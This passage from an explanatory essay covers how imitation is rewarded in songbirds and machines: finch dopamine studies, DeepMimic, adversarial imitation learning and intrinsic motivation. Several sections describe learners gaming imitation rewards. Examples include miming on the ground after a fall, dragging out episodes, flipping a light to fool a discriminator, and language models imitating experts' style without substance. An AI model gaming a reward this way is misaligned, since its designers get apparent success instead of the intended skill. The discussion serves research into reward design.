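In the finch, dopamine helps determine which sounds the bird tries to copy. This looks like a mechanism for choosing whom to copy, which the LessWrong proposal lacked. The American infants who learned Mandarin sounds from live company but not from recordings may be a similar case, although nobody has shown that they use the same mechanism. Dopamine's role in choosing what to copy is separate from the reward for practising well. When Tanaka and colleagues blocked dopamine receptors in Area X, a song-specialised part of the basal ganglia (deep brain structures involved in learning movements), the birds still memorised and copied their tutor.

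### Better or worse than expected

Area X matters once the bird starts to sing. It receives dopamine from another midbrain area. In *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds*, Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues (2016) recorded from that area's neurons in 26 singing finches. A computer detected one chosen syllable in each bird's song. On a little under half the times the bird sang it, chosen at random, a loudspeaker played a 50-millisecond snippet of other sound over the syllable, so that he seemed to hear himself sing it wrong. The snippet was as loud as normal song and similar in frequency.

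Of 125 neurons, 17 responded to the distortion, all in the same way. About 58 milliseconds after a distortion began, their firing fell by 75% on average. When the distortion didn't come, the same neurons fired 77% more than usual at the exact moment when it would have come. On those renditions, the bird had avoided an error he had come to expect, though his singing was otherwise ordinary. Of the 14 neurons that the researchers could confirm as projecting to Area X, 13 responded.

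One can write this as a reward. Let *m* be the match between the syllable the bird hears himself sing and the stored one, from 0 (nothing alike) to 1 (identical), and let *e* be the match he expected from recent practice. The dopamine signal is then roughly

*m* − *e*

A positive value strengthens whatever the bird just did, and a negative value weakens it. Suppose he expects a match of 0.50 and, after each rendition, moves his expectation halfway towards the result:

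| Rendition | Match | Expected match | Signal | Next expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 | +0.20 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.60 | +0.20 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.70 | −0.10 | 0.65 |

The third rendition is a better copy than he expected to manage at the start, and would have earned +0.10 if he had sung it first, but he now expects better, so it counts as a lapse. Gadagkar points out that comparing each attempt with what the bird expects lets a beginner learn from small improvements while he is still far from the tutor's song. In reinforcement learning terms, *m* is the imitation reward. Subtracting *e* changes how strongly each attempt pushes the bird towards the best song, but not which song is best.

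A second experiment tested whether the neurons' response reflects the actual match minus the expected match. In ten birds, the team distorted one syllable about half the time and another about 20% of the time. If a clean syllable has a match score of 0.9 and a distorted one 0.3, the bird should expect an average of 0.60 from the first syllable and 0.78 from the second. A clean rendition would then exceed the expected score by 0.30 for the first syllable and 0.12 for the second. The neurons showed a similar pattern, with firing rising by 67% after a clean rendition of the first syllable and by 22% after a clean rendition of the second.

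The formula does worse on the distorted renditions. It predicts a much bigger drop for the syllable that is rarely distorted than for the other (−0.48 against −0.30), but the actual drops were about the same (63% and 59%). Gadagkar and colleagues note that the responses of dopamine neurons in mammals also scale weakly with the size of a disappointment over food or juice. One likely reason is that a neuron's firing rate can't fall below zero, which leaves little room to register a very bad surprise.

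The neurons did not respond when a silent bird heard recordings of his own song with and without the distortion, which is evidence against the idea that the birds just disliked the noise. *Shared mechanisms of auditory and non-auditory vocal learning in the songbird brain* adds that finches can even come to prefer a perch where they hear bursts of noise. It also says that in many experiments of this type, it is hard to tell whether the birds respond to the noise as an error in their song or as something unpleasant.

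The experiment also can't show whether the birds wanted to sound like their tutors or like themselves. They were adults, and an adult's usual song is already his finished copy of his tutor's.

### From dopamine to a changed song

The evidence so far shows only that dopamine activity accompanies good and bad renditions. In 2018 two groups tested whether dopamine also changes the song: Hisey, Kearney and Mooney, in *A common neural circuit mechanism for internally guided and externally reinforced forms of motor learning*, and a team led by Lei Xiao. A computer measured the pitch of one syllable as an adult bird sang it, and a light triggered dopamine release in Area X whenever the pitch fell in a chosen range. Over several days the bird shifted the syllable's pitch towards that range. When the light instead inhibited the dopamine terminals, the pitch moved away from the range. Drugs that block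 one type of dopamine receptor eliminated the effect.

*Expression of FoxP2 in the basal ganglia regulates vocal motor sequences in the adult songbird*, from the same laboratory as the Xiao study, reproduced the pitch shifts with 3 to 12 days of stimulation. It also reports that birds given extra dopamine began, as a side effect, to repeat syllables at the beginning or end of their song.

The researchers pushed each bird away from his finished song, so the new pitch was not a better copy of anything. The circuit therefore strengthens whatever came just before the dopamine, rather than specialising in copying. Normally, a good match triggers the dopamine. The same input also supports learning when experimenters stimulate a bird's skin for singing at certain pitches, regardless of how good the copy is. The finch imitates because his brain compares his singing with a stored song, and that comparison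 is the least understood part of the process. Mandelblat-Cerf, Las and colleagues (2014), in *A role for descending auditory cortical projections in songbird vocal learning*, found a candidate site for it, which receives input from hearing areas and projects to the dopamine neurons. Lesions there impaired learning. But nobody knows how the brain uses a remembered song to score a new one.

Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, measured dopamine in Area X during ordinary learning, with no distortion or stimulation. They tracked 25 syllables in six young males between 61 and 100 days old. They scored each rendition by how far it was from the bird's eventual adult version, compared with the average of his previous eleven renditions. Dopamine rose after each day's best tenth of renditions for 24 of the 25 syllables and fell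 after the worst tenth for all 25. Over the next few hundred renditions, the song tended to move towards the versions that had come with more dopamine.

A correction to the article later reported that a processing error had clipped 15.9% of the audio data. The researchers redid the analyses and say their conclusions still hold, but they amended some results, so the exact counts may have changed.

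A more basic worry is that Kasdin and colleagues measured quality against each bird's own adult song, not his tutor's. Suppose a bird's dopamine rose whenever he made some arbitrary sound unrelated to the tutor's song. If dopamine strengthens what precedes it, his adult song would come to include that sound. Dopamine would then have been highest for renditions close to the adult song, just as in the real data, even though he had copied nobody.

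When a young bird was working a piece of his tutor's syllable into his own, renditions that contained the piece came with more dopamine than renditions that lacked it. An arbitrary reward would probably not produce this pattern. Kasdin and colleagues say that proving causation will require experiments that raise or lower dopamine for particular syllables while the bird is still learning. In a cruder version of this test, juveniles with depleted dopamine in Area X grew up to be poorer copyists, according to the 2025 review *Neural mechanism of dopamine modulating singing related behavior in songbirds*.

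Songbirds still need the dopamine signal after they have learned their song. In a preprint, *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, Xiao and Roberts (2026) found that bursts of dopamine move from later in the song towards its beginning as the song matures. When they inhibited dopamine at the start of adult songs, the songs gradually and severely deteriorated. This might matter to a designer who hopes to switch off an imitation reward after training, although an artificial policy, apparently unlike a bird's brain, can stay fixed without it.

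### How far this resembles speech

A young finch has a much easier problem than a child learning to speak. By about 35 days old, he has typically memorized the one song he will ever need, so every later attempt has a fixed target. A child who learns "hot!" has to apply it to stoves nobody has shown her, and eventually use it in sentences nobody has said before. A finch's syllable doesn't refer to anything, so we can't test whether he uses it correctly in new cases. A bird that copied perfectly could do well on everything this circuit measures without understanding anything.

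Accuracy is also the only kind of success that the practising bird's signal reflects. Alone in a soundproof room, he can't learn whether a syllable appeals to females. But Roeser, Gadagkar and colleagues (2023), in *Dopaminergic error signals retune to social feedback during courtship*, found that once a male finch is courting, the same dopamine signals respond less to errors in his song and more to the female's calls. In cowbirds, females' responses shape learning itself. Meredith West and Andrew King reported in 1988 that young males tend to keep the song elements that make a female flick her wings. Their learning is closer to that of the infants who restructured their babbling when their mothers replied to it.

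It is uncertain whether people have a similar circuit, but some evidence suggests they do. *A hypothesis on a role of oxytocin in the social mechanisms of speech and vocal learning* describes a region in the human basal ganglia that resembles Area X and shares many of its distinctive patterns of gene activity. People with a damaged copy of the gene FOXP2 have serious trouble with speech, and finches repeat syllables when researchers reduce the gene's activity in Area X. Mooney's laboratory also says, in a grant abstract on Grantome, that speech disorders are typical of diseases that affect this dopamine circuitry. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because such diseases often disturb movement in general, including the movements needed for speech.

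The nearest human equivalent of the finch's error signal is an electrical response at the front of the scalp that appears when people make mistakes while speaking or playing music. Gadagkar and colleagues suggest that it may be related to dopamine neurons. But an adult who notices a slip of the tongue could be comparing it with what she meant to say, not with someone else's voice. *Synaptic connectivity of sensorimotor circuits for vocal imitation in the songbird* notes that the connections between the neurons involved in human speech will be difficult to map. Nobody has yet measured dopamine in a baby as her "ah" becomes more like her mother's.

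## How to write imitation into a reward function

Nobody knows how a finch's brain scores his singing against the song he remembers. An engineer who wants a machine to learn in a similar way has to write down the scoring rule, and the instruction "copy the demonstrator" leaves most of that rule unspecified.

Suppose a designer wants a household robot to learn to stir a pan by watching a cook. The robot might get a video of her or the positions of her joints over time, but it can't observe the commands her brain sends to her muscles. Basic behavioural cloning can't be used here because its loss requires the demonstrator's actions. A reward can be computed without them. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) describes a method by Torabi and colleagues that learns from state transitions alone, meaning how the scene changes from one moment to the next.

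The robot's arm also differs from the cook's. It may have a gripper instead of fingers, or an elbow that bends both ways, so the designer has to specify which of its movements count as the same as hers. Roboticists call this the correspondence problem. The designer can compare joint angles if the two bodies have the same joints, or the path of the spoon for almost any body, though the robot may then hold its arm in a way no cook would. The designer could also compare what happens to the soup, but that would reward the result more than the imitation.

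Then the designer needs a measure of similarity, which can be a fixed formula or a network that learns to tell the robot from the cook. Somebody also has to decide whom the robot copies, and in nearly all the systems below, the designer does this in advance. Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* that children are less restricted, because they also learn from watching people who aren't trying to teach them. They examined three artificial agents that set their own goals and accept some teaching, and none could do this.

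Finally, the designer has to weigh the imitation reward against other rewards. If it is small compared with the reward for good soup, the robot may ignore the cook. If it is large, the robot may keep stirring after the pan has boiled dry, because the cook in the recording was still stirring at that point.

### Matching a recorded motion

*DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018) trained simulated characters to walk, cartwheel, kick and do backflips by using a fixed formula to reward them for resembling a recorded motion. For the human-shaped character, each recording was a motion-capture clip of a person, between about half a second and five seconds long. A clip contains poses but no forces, so the character has to learn by trial and error which forces produce the poses. The backflip lasts 1.75 seconds and took 72 million practice steps to learn, or about four weeks of simulated time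 at 30 steps a second.

When the character also has a task, such as hitting a target, its reward at each step is

reward = 0.7 × imitation + 0.3 × task

The imitation part is a weighted sum too:

imitation = 0.65 × pose + 0.15 × hands and feet + 0.1 × joint velocities + 0.1 × centre of mass

The pose term is

pose = exp(−2 × sum of d²)

where d is the angle, in radians, between a joint of the character and the same joint in the clip, and the sum runs over all the joints. A perfect match scores 1. If ten joints are each off by 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), the score is 0.82. If one joint is off by a full radian and the others are perfect, the total error is the same but the score is only 0.14, because the formula squares each error. The term for hands and feet has the same shape, and is strict: a foot 10 centimetres out of place brings it down to 0.67, and 30 centimetres to 0.03.

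The exponential gives little guidance early in training. If a joint's error falls from 0.5 to 0.4 radians, the pose score rises from 0.61 to 0.73. An equal improvement from 2.0 to 1.9 raises it from 0.0003 to 0.0007, which is too little to learn much from. A character that can't yet do a backflip spends its practice in this range of large errors.

Peng and colleagues got around this partly by changing how practice begins and ends. Each attempt starts from a random point in the clip, so the character sometimes finds itself upside down in mid-air, already matching the demonstrator, and can learn the landing before the jump. An attempt also ends as soon as the character's torso or head touches the ground, and it earns nothing for the remaining time. The team then removed each of these features in turn. The scores below are average returns on a scale from 0 to 1, rounded to two decimal places:

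| Skill | Both features | No random starts | No ending at a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Sideflip | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Spinkick | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| Walk | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Scores for the acrobatic skills dropped by more than half when attempts continued after a fall. Peng and colleagues say that ending attempts early rules out solutions in which the character falls over and mimes the motion on the ground. From there it can still match many of the joint angles, and joint angles make up most of the imitation reward.

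The backflip trained without random starts is more worrying, because it scored only 0.06 below the full method even though the character never learned to flip. It made a small backwards hop and stayed upright. Someone who read only the scores would have concluded that random starts barely matter for backflips. Peng and colleagues found the problem by looking at the motion. They ran most of these tests only once, but they say the behaviour was consistent when they repeated them.

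They also tested what happens without one of the two rewards. In one task the character had to kick a randomly placed target, and in another it had to hit a target with a thrown ball. Each policy had 100 trials:

| Task | Both rewards | Imitation only | Task only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick the target | 99% | 19% | 55% |
| Throw a ball at the target | 75% | 5% | 93% |

A character with only the imitation reward wasn't rewarded for aiming, so it presumably kicked and pitched much as in the clip, wherever the target was. This kind of copying fails in new cases, and adding the task reward largely fixed it. For throwing, though, the character did best with no imitation reward. It ran at the target with the ball in its hand instead of throwing it. The task reward allowed this, so only the imitation reward made the character throw. Whether that justifies an 18-point lower success rate depends on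 whether the designer wanted the character to throw the ball or just to hit the target with it.

Peng and colleagues handled the correspondence problem by copying the person's joint angles unchanged to a simulated Atlas, a humanoid robot, and training new policies for the same skills. The Atlas model weighs 170 kilograms, nearly four times as much as the original character, but it scored 0.846 on running and 0.630 on the backflip. When they instead ran the original character's policies on the Atlas, it scored 0.013 and 0.014. The heavier body could use the same target poses but needed different forces to reach them.

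Copying joint angles works only because the two bodies have matching joints. The team also trained a simulated Tyrannosaurus and dragon, for which no motion capture was available. They used motions that artists had made for those bodies, so they did not have to solve the correspondence problem.

The system can also choose between demonstrations to a limited extent. Given several clips, the character receives the imitation reward for whichever clip it currently matches best. With five clips of walking and turning, it mostly matched the forward walk while its target direction stayed constant and shifted towards the turning clips when the direction changed. If the clips were very different, such as a sideflip and a frontflip, the policy could learn to copy only some of them. This is a reasonable way to choose among versions of one skill, but it favours the demonstrator who is easiest to match,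 regardless of how good that demonstrator is.

### Training a network to tell the difference

Someone had to decide that pose should count for 0.65 and joint velocities for 0.1, and nobody could easily write such a formula for stirring soup or for a polite reply. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, replaced the formula with a discriminator, a network that they trained to tell the learner's behaviour from the demonstrator's. Given a situation and an action, it outputs a number D between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the behaviour is the demonstrator's. (Ho and Ermon's own D is the probability that the behaviour is the learner's, so their formulas look reversed.)

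Training repeats a short cycle. The learner acts for a while using its current policy. The discriminator then receives a mixture of the learner's behaviour and the demonstrator's, and training adjusts it to raise

average of ln D over the demonstrator's behaviour + average of ln(1 − D) over the learner's

so that D moves towards 1 on the demonstrator's behaviour and towards 0 on the learner's. Next, reinforcement learning changes the policy slightly to earn more of the reward

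−ln(1 − D)

which grows as the discriminator becomes more convinced that it is seeing the demonstrator. Because the learner now behaves differently, the discriminator needs retraining, and the cycle begins again.

The best possible discriminator's output, D, is the demonstrator's share of each behaviour. Suppose the adult at the stove says "hot!" 90% of the time and "careful" 10%, while the learner says "hot!" 99% of the time and "careful" 1%. For "careful", D is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01), or about 0.91, and the reward is 2.40. For "hot!", D is about 0.48 and the reward is 0.65. The learner therefore gains by saying "careful" more often, until it says each word as often as the adult does. At that point D is 0.5 and the reward is 0.69 for both words, so the learner gains nothing by changing further.

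Like cloning, an adversarial reward preserves the demonstrator's mix of behaviour, which a simple reward for matching words does not. Ho and Ermon show that their method pushes the learner towards the demonstrator's whole pattern of situations and actions. Cloning fits each moment separately, so small errors can add up and carry the learner into situations the demonstrator never met. An adversarial reward scores the learner in those situations too.

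Ho and Ermon compared the methods on nine simulated control tasks. On the hardest, making a humanoid walk, cloning never got above 60% of the expert's performance, while the adversarial method matched the expert with every amount of demonstration data they tried. On a simple reaching task, cloning needed fewer demonstrations. The experts were policies they had already trained with the true reward, and such experts are more consistent than people.

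The comparison also made cloning unnecessarily hard. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) notes that the standard test keeps only one in every twenty steps of each demonstration, to make imitation more difficult, and that cloning is competitive when it gets the full recording. The adversarial method also needs far more practice. It can work with as few as 200 recorded steps from the expert, but the learner may need to take up to 25 million steps itself. Kostrikov and colleagues cut this about tenfold on average by reusing old practice data. Millions of steps might be tolerable in a simulation, but on a physical robot they would wear out the equipment.

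For *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group recorded 610,608 episodes of human demonstrations in a virtual playroom. One person typed a request, such as to lift an object next to a table, and another carried it out. Agents that only learned to predict people's actions did worse than agents that also practised interacting with each other, using a method based on inferring a reward from human behaviour.

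The group also gives a good argument for starting with imitation. If an untrained agent succeeds once in a thousand tries, a person has to watch about a thousand tries to see one success to reward. An agent that already behaves roughly like a person succeeds often enough for the feedback to be informative.

### Earning the reward by delay

The reward −ln(1 − D) is never negative. Even behaviour that the discriminator confidently classifies as the learner's gets a small positive reward, so a learner can make up for poor imitation by prolonging the episode.

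Suppose the cook carries a pan to the table in ten steps. A robot that copies her so well that D is 0.5 throughout gets a reward of 0.69 a step, or 6.9 in total. A robot that wanders around the kitchen for a hundred steps, with D at only 0.2, gets 0.22 a step but 22.3 in total, about three times as much for a worse imitation. (These totals don't discount later rewards.)

Kostrikov and colleagues show that this can happen even when the discriminator keeps learning, as it does in a real system. In a kitchen version of their example, the cook moves a pan from the stove to the counter and then to the table. The robot moves it from the stove to the counter, back to the stove, to the counter again and then to the table. The best discriminator for this situation gives the backward move a D of 0, because the cook never made it, so the reward for that move is zero. It gives the move from stove to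 counter a D of 0.5 and the move from counter to table a D of two thirds, for rewards of 0.69 and 1.10. The total reward is 1.79 for the cook's route and 2.48 for the robot's, because the robot is rewarded twice for moving the pan from stove to counter. A standard discount of 1% per step hardly changes these totals (1.78 against 2.44).

In some tasks, the right behaviour is to keep going for longer. In the Hopper, a standard test, a simulated one-legged robot has to keep hopping without falling over. Kostrikov and colleagues gave it an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 whatever the robot did, so the robot earned a reward of 0.69 for every step it stayed up. Without any information about the expert, it reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than behavioural cloning. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that a system has learned to imitate.

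Using ln D as the reward produces the opposite fault, because ln D is never positive. A hundred steps of good imitation at D = 0.5 give a total reward of −69.3, while falling over on the first step gives −4.6, even at D = 0.01. A learner that finds imitation difficult therefore gets more reward by ending the attempt quickly. Researchers have also combined the two formulas into ln D − ln(1 − D), which can be positive or negative. But early in training the discriminator easily identifies the learner's behaviour, so most of the rewards are negative and the learner may again quit early.

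Kostrikov and colleagues trace all this to what happens after an attempt ends. These systems usually give zero reward from then on, which is worse than continuing if the learner's rewards are all positive and better if they are all negative. They fix this by treating "finished" as one more situation that the discriminator scores. If the cook finishes in ten steps, her demonstration also includes being finished from the eleventh step on. Suppose the robot's attempts are scored for a hundred steps, even if it finishes sooner. If it finishes on time and D stays at 0.5, it now earns 69.3, compared with 22.3 for the robot that dithers.

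They tested the repair on a simulated robot arm that had to reach for a block or push one block next to another as quickly as possible. People gave the demonstrations using a virtual reality headset and hand controller. With −ln(1 − D) and no score for being finished, the arm failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations, but it learned quickly with the repair.

### Irrelevant differences

A discriminator learns whatever separates the learner from the demonstrator, and skill may not be the easiest difference to find. Suppose the videos of the cook show her in daylight and the robot practises at night. The discriminator can then tell them apart by brightness alone. D is close to 0 for anything the robot does, so good stirring gets as little reward as bad stirring and the robot has nothing to learn from. If the robot can reach the light switch, the result may be worse, because turning on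 the light would make it look more like the cook than stirring well would.

The designer can crop the window out of the picture or give the discriminator only the position of the spoon, but this requires knowing in advance which details are irrelevant. Kostrikov and colleagues used a more general method, a gradient penalty, which discourages the discriminator's output from changing too sharply when its input changes slightly. They added it because their discriminator easily overfitted, learning accidental details of the data. The penalty makes training more stable, but the discriminator could probably still detect a difference as obvious as that between day and night.

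*A Survey of Deep Network Solutions for Learning Control in Robotics* (2016) describes a method for learning from third-person demonstrations, in which the learner watches someone else act. The method adds a training objective, called a domain confusion loss, that pushes the network to represent images without revealing which setting they came from. In the kitchen example, the network would have to leave out brightness and camera angle, and ideally also the difference between an arm and a gripper, so the method also partly addresses the correspondence problem.

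This can go wrong if all the pictures of good stirring come from the cook's kitchen and all those of bad stirring come from the robot's. The quality of the stirring then also indicates the kitchen, so a network that hides the kitchen may hide the quality too. Some footage of bad stirring in the cook's kitchen would help to separate the two.

### Rewarding agents for being alike

So far the demonstrator has been a fixed recording. If it is another learning agent instead, the reward can change the behaviour of both agents.

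Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, studied this in simple computer games. In one of them, five agents earn points by picking apples, which stop growing if waste builds up in a river. Clearing the waste earns nothing, so each agent does best to leave it to the others. One agent, the innovator, cares only about its own apples. The other four, the imitators, also want apples but have an additional imitation reward:

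−(imitator's helpfulness − innovator's helpfulness)²

In this game, helpfulness is a count of the waste an agent has removed, with older removals counting less. If the innovator's helpfulness is 3 and an imitator's is 1, the imitator's reward is −4, and it rises to 0 if the imitator catches up.

The innovator learned to clean because the imitators cleaned when it did and slacked off when it didn't. The group removed more waste and picked far more apples than a group of selfish agents. When the researchers then put several copies of the trained innovator in the game without any imitators, cleaning quickly declined, because the innovator's cooperation had depended on being copied.

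The result depended on what the reward compared. In another version, the imitators had only a KL penalty, which here penalized them for choosing different actions from the innovator's usual ones in the same situation. This group did no better than selfish agents. Such imitators copy the innovator's general habits but don't respond to what the innovator has just done, so the innovator has nothing to gain by behaving better.

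Eccles and colleagues also built a version in which the imitators learn what counts as helpful. A network estimates how much each of the innovator's actions raises the imitator's future reward, and the imitator uses the same network to score its own actions. In the river game, this version performed nearly as well as the one with the hand-written measure. But it requires both agents to have the same available actions, see the situation in the same way and earn points by the same rules, conditions that a robot and a cook would not meet.

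The agents can also maximize the imitation reward by never helping, since both scores are then 0. In the river game, the agents' reward for apples rules this out. If the imitation reward were their only reward, they could sit still forever and receive the maximum.

### Imitation as the only motive

In *Wanting to be Understood*, Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025) wanted agents that would engage with each other without any other reward, as they believe infants do. They put two agents on a circle where each can move left, move right or stay still. An agent feels a contact when it meets the other agent, a fixed object, or a "shadow" that follows the other agent at a constant distance. All three contacts feel the same, but both agents feel the contact only when they meet each other. Each agent knows only its own position, whether it has just felt a contact, its last action and its last reward,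 so it can't tell directly when it has met its partner.

The imitation reward compares the first five of the agent's last ten steps with the second five. Suppose agent A stays still while agent B moves back and forth across it, so that A feels contact start, stop and start again. If A then moves and produces the same pattern, it earns a reward for imitating. An agent also earns a reward for apparently having been imitated if it produces a pattern by moving and then feels the same pattern while staying still.

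The reward counts only the starts and stops of contacts, and one half of the pattern has to come from the agent's own movement, so two agents that do nothing earn no reward. This removes the trivial solution that Fernando and colleagues identify in Eccles and colleagues' formula.

They trained five pairs of agents with this reward, and another five with a reward for curiosity. Under the curiosity reward, each agent had a small network that predicted whether it was about to feel a contact. The less likely the network had rated what then happened, the more the agent earned, so it earned most when a confident prediction turned out to be wrong. In a typical run the agents preferred each other for a short time early on but ended up with no preference, even though a partner is harder to predict than a fixed object and so should have been more rewarding. They could always find events they had predicted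 badly without a partner, by exploiting weak points in their own predictions.

With the imitation reward, contacts between the two agents far outnumbered contacts with shadows or fixed objects. An agent sitting still beside a fixed object feels no starts or stops, so it has nothing to copy. Only the partner and its shadow can provide that movement, and the shadow brings in a limited amount of reward. The preference for a partner is therefore largely built into the definition of the reward. The experiment also shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can find the partner from so little information.

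The agents crossed and uncrossed each other in the same patterns over and over, because the reward depends only on matching and the easiest pattern to match is one that both agents already know. This is better than doing nothing, but it would be a poor basis for learning to speak.

Each agent had also trained with only one partner. Fernando and colleagues don't expect the policies to work with other partners, and suggest drawing pairs at random from a larger group, which they had not yet tried. An agent that can imitate only its training partner has learned something closer to a routine specific to that pair than a general ability to copy.

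With a relaxed reward, the agents again preferred each other, but their exchanges were more varied. An agent's action no longer had to match what it had just felt or what it felt next, as long as the action was statistically informative about each.

The researchers then gave one agent points whenever its partner was in a particular half of the circle. Only that agent knew which half, and the partner got no points for being there. The first agent learned to steer its partner to the correct half by interacting with it, but only with the social reward. That reward was for mutual influence, and the team doesn't report the same test for strict imitation.

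### Learned imitation rewards for language models

In 2025 several groups tried giving language models a learned imitation reward in addition to their training to predict text. The model writes its own answer to a question, and a second network scores how closely the answer resembles an expert's.

*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) applies this to questions that need extended reasoning. Developers usually train models on such questions by rewarding correct answers, but this requires an automatic way to check them, which many kinds of question lack. This method needs only a collection of questions with expert answers. A critic learns to tell the expert's answers from the model's, while the model learns to write answers that the critic mistakes for the expert's. Both write out their reasoning before they respond. The critic has the same role as Ho and Ermon's discriminator, but it judges whole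 answers instead of single movements.

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward that also scores the steps leading to an answer. The reward can apply to a whole chain of reasoning, to sections of it, or to each small piece. After training, the critic that assigns the reward can also rank several answers to the same question and help locate where an argument went wrong.

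A language model can presumably also earn such rewards without imitating the substance of the experts' answers. If experts write longer answers than the model, or say "it follows that" more often, a critic can use those differences to tell them apart, and the model can earn reward by writing at length and using the phrase more. The problem is the same as in the lit kitchen, except that the model can easily change what the critic relies on, since it controls every stylistic feature of its answer.

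*Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025) includes a possible remedy. Its discriminator scores short slices of the model's reasoning, and the training objective combines the standard adversarial objective with a reward for scores that agree with whether the final answer was correct. A discriminator that favoured expert-sounding nonsense would earn less of that reward. But this remedy requires known correct answers, and *Escaping the Verifier* was attractive because it didn't need them. For an open question with no answer key, the discriminator can still judge whether the model sounds like an expert, but it has no independent way to check whether the model is right.

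## How imitation can arise without a reward for it

DeepMimic's characters copy because their designers rewarded resemblance, whereas the child who shouts "hot!" copies the word because it brings her father running. If learners reliably come to copy for reasons other than a reward for resemblance, a designer may not need to build in an imitation drive. Such a reason could be an interest in learning, a preference for sounds that are easy to process, or the ordinary reward for succeeding at a task.

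### Copying to make progress

In *The progress drive hypothesis*, Kaplan and Oudeyer (2007) ask what pushes infants and animals to imitate. They note that early imitation seems to appear before children clearly distinguish themselves from other people, and argue that its cause should therefore not rely on the notions of self and other. That would rule out a wish to be like someone else. The argument is weaker if copying emerges only around six months, as Oostenbroek's team thought, but Kaplan and Oudeyer's alternative explanation doesn't depend on it.

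The alternative is a progress drive, which rewards a learner for getting better at predicting, whatever it is doing. Kaplan and Oudeyer, in *In search of the neural circuits of intrinsic motivation*, define the reward as a fall in error:

progress = average error a little while ago − average error now

Suppose a robot can play with its own voice, try to copy the adult's "hot!", or listen to radio static. Each time, it predicts what it will hear and then measures its error on a scale from 0 to 1. It spends most of its time on whatever has recently brought the largest fall in error, but occasionally tries the others. Its errors over a week might look like this (the figures are invented):

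| Day | Own sounds | Copying "hot!" | Static | Largest fall since the day before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70 | |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.70 | own sounds (0.30) |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.71 | own sounds (0.20) |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.70 | copying (0.14) |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.70 | copying (0.36) |
| 6 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.69 | copying (0.09) |
| 7 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.70 | copying (0.01) |

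At first the robot makes the most progress by babbling, because it controls its voice too poorly to learn much from attempts at "hot!" By day 4 it has enough control to make more progress by copying. By day 7 it has almost nothing left to learn from either activity, so it will look for something new, perhaps a harder word. Copying has appeared and faded as a stage, although the reward makes no reference to the adult.

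A robot rewarded for large errors would instead end up listening to static, where its error never falls. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) gives the example of a robot that keeps running into a wall because it can't predict how it will bounce.

Rewarding progress also fails if the robot compares its latest error with its previous one regardless of the activity. It can then listen to static (error 0.70), switch to babbling (0.21) and collect a reward of 0.49 without learning anything, which is more than it earns on any day in the table. Kaplan and Oudeyer report that a robot with this reward would typically alternate between jumping against walls and sitting still.

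The robot therefore has to compare its errors within similar kinds of situations, without being given a list of activities in advance. In the method that Oudeyer and colleagues propose, it starts by treating all situations as one region. When a region has accumulated enough experiences, the robot splits it into two regions with more uniform contents, each with its own predictor and error record. Progress in a region is typically the difference between the average of its latest 26 errors and the same average 15 attempts earlier.

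In their 2006 experiment, Oudeyer and Kaplan placed a robot with this drive among objects, some of which could communicate with it. The robot first explored the objects that couldn't communicate, then focused on vocal interaction, though it had no specific drive to communicate. Oudeyer and Kaplan describe the experiment as a "tool for thought" about children. It shows that a general interest in learning can lead a robot to interact with a partner, but an interest in vocal exchanges is not the same as copying.

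### Choosing when to ask

A robot can also use progress to decide when it needs a teacher. Nguyen (2024), in *The intrinsic motivation of reinforcement and imitation learning for sequential tasks*, describes learners that choose between practising alone and requesting a demonstration, and choose which teacher to ask. They measure progress in competence, meaning how much closer they have been getting to their goals. For each task, every option has a value:

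value = κ × recent progress on that task with that option

Nguyen describes κ as the cost of an option, which reflects, for example, how available or willing a teacher is. Because κ multiplies the progress, it has to be smaller for a less available teacher.

Suppose a robot learning to stir has recently improved by 0.05 per attempt when practising alone (κ = 1), by 0.20 after watching a busy cook (κ = 0.5) and by 0.04 after watching an idle flatmate (κ = 1). Multiplying each improvement by κ gives values of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.04, so the robot asks the cook. Once her demonstrations improve its stirring by only 0.06 per attempt, their value drops to 0.03 and the robot goes back to practising alone. It might still ask the flatmate about washing up if watching him helps there. The learner therefore doesn't need a teacher who is good at everything. Nguyen reports that such learners cope better with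 poor teaching and need fewer demonstrations.

One simulation applied this kind of choice to speech. The learner controlled a model of the human vocal tract and could either choose its own target sounds or try to reproduce one of two sounds made by a simulated adult. It updated its knowledge of its own voice after every 400 attempts. For about the first 450 updates, the learner made no progress when it tried to match the adult, and it mostly explored alone. Once it began to make progress, it imitated more until it could reproduce the adult's sounds well, then returned to exploring. Learners with different adults sounded alike early on and diverged later.

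That sequence resembles the invented week above, and it roughly fits infants, who play with their voices long before the language around them has much influence. But copying was easier in the simulation than it is for a baby, because the learner's vocal tract could produce the adult's sounds exactly. The designers had also supplied imitation as one of two options, so the learner worked out when to copy but didn't have to discover that copying was possible.

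### Copying what is easy to hear

In *Imitation learning based on an intrinsic motivation mechanism for efficient coding*, the neuroscientist Jochen Triesch (2013) derives copying from a different internal reward. He starts from the idea that the senses represent their input as compactly as they can. An earlier model, rewarded for better encoding, had learned to point two simulated eyes at the same spot because two matching images are easier to encode than two different ones. The method also worked on a real robot.

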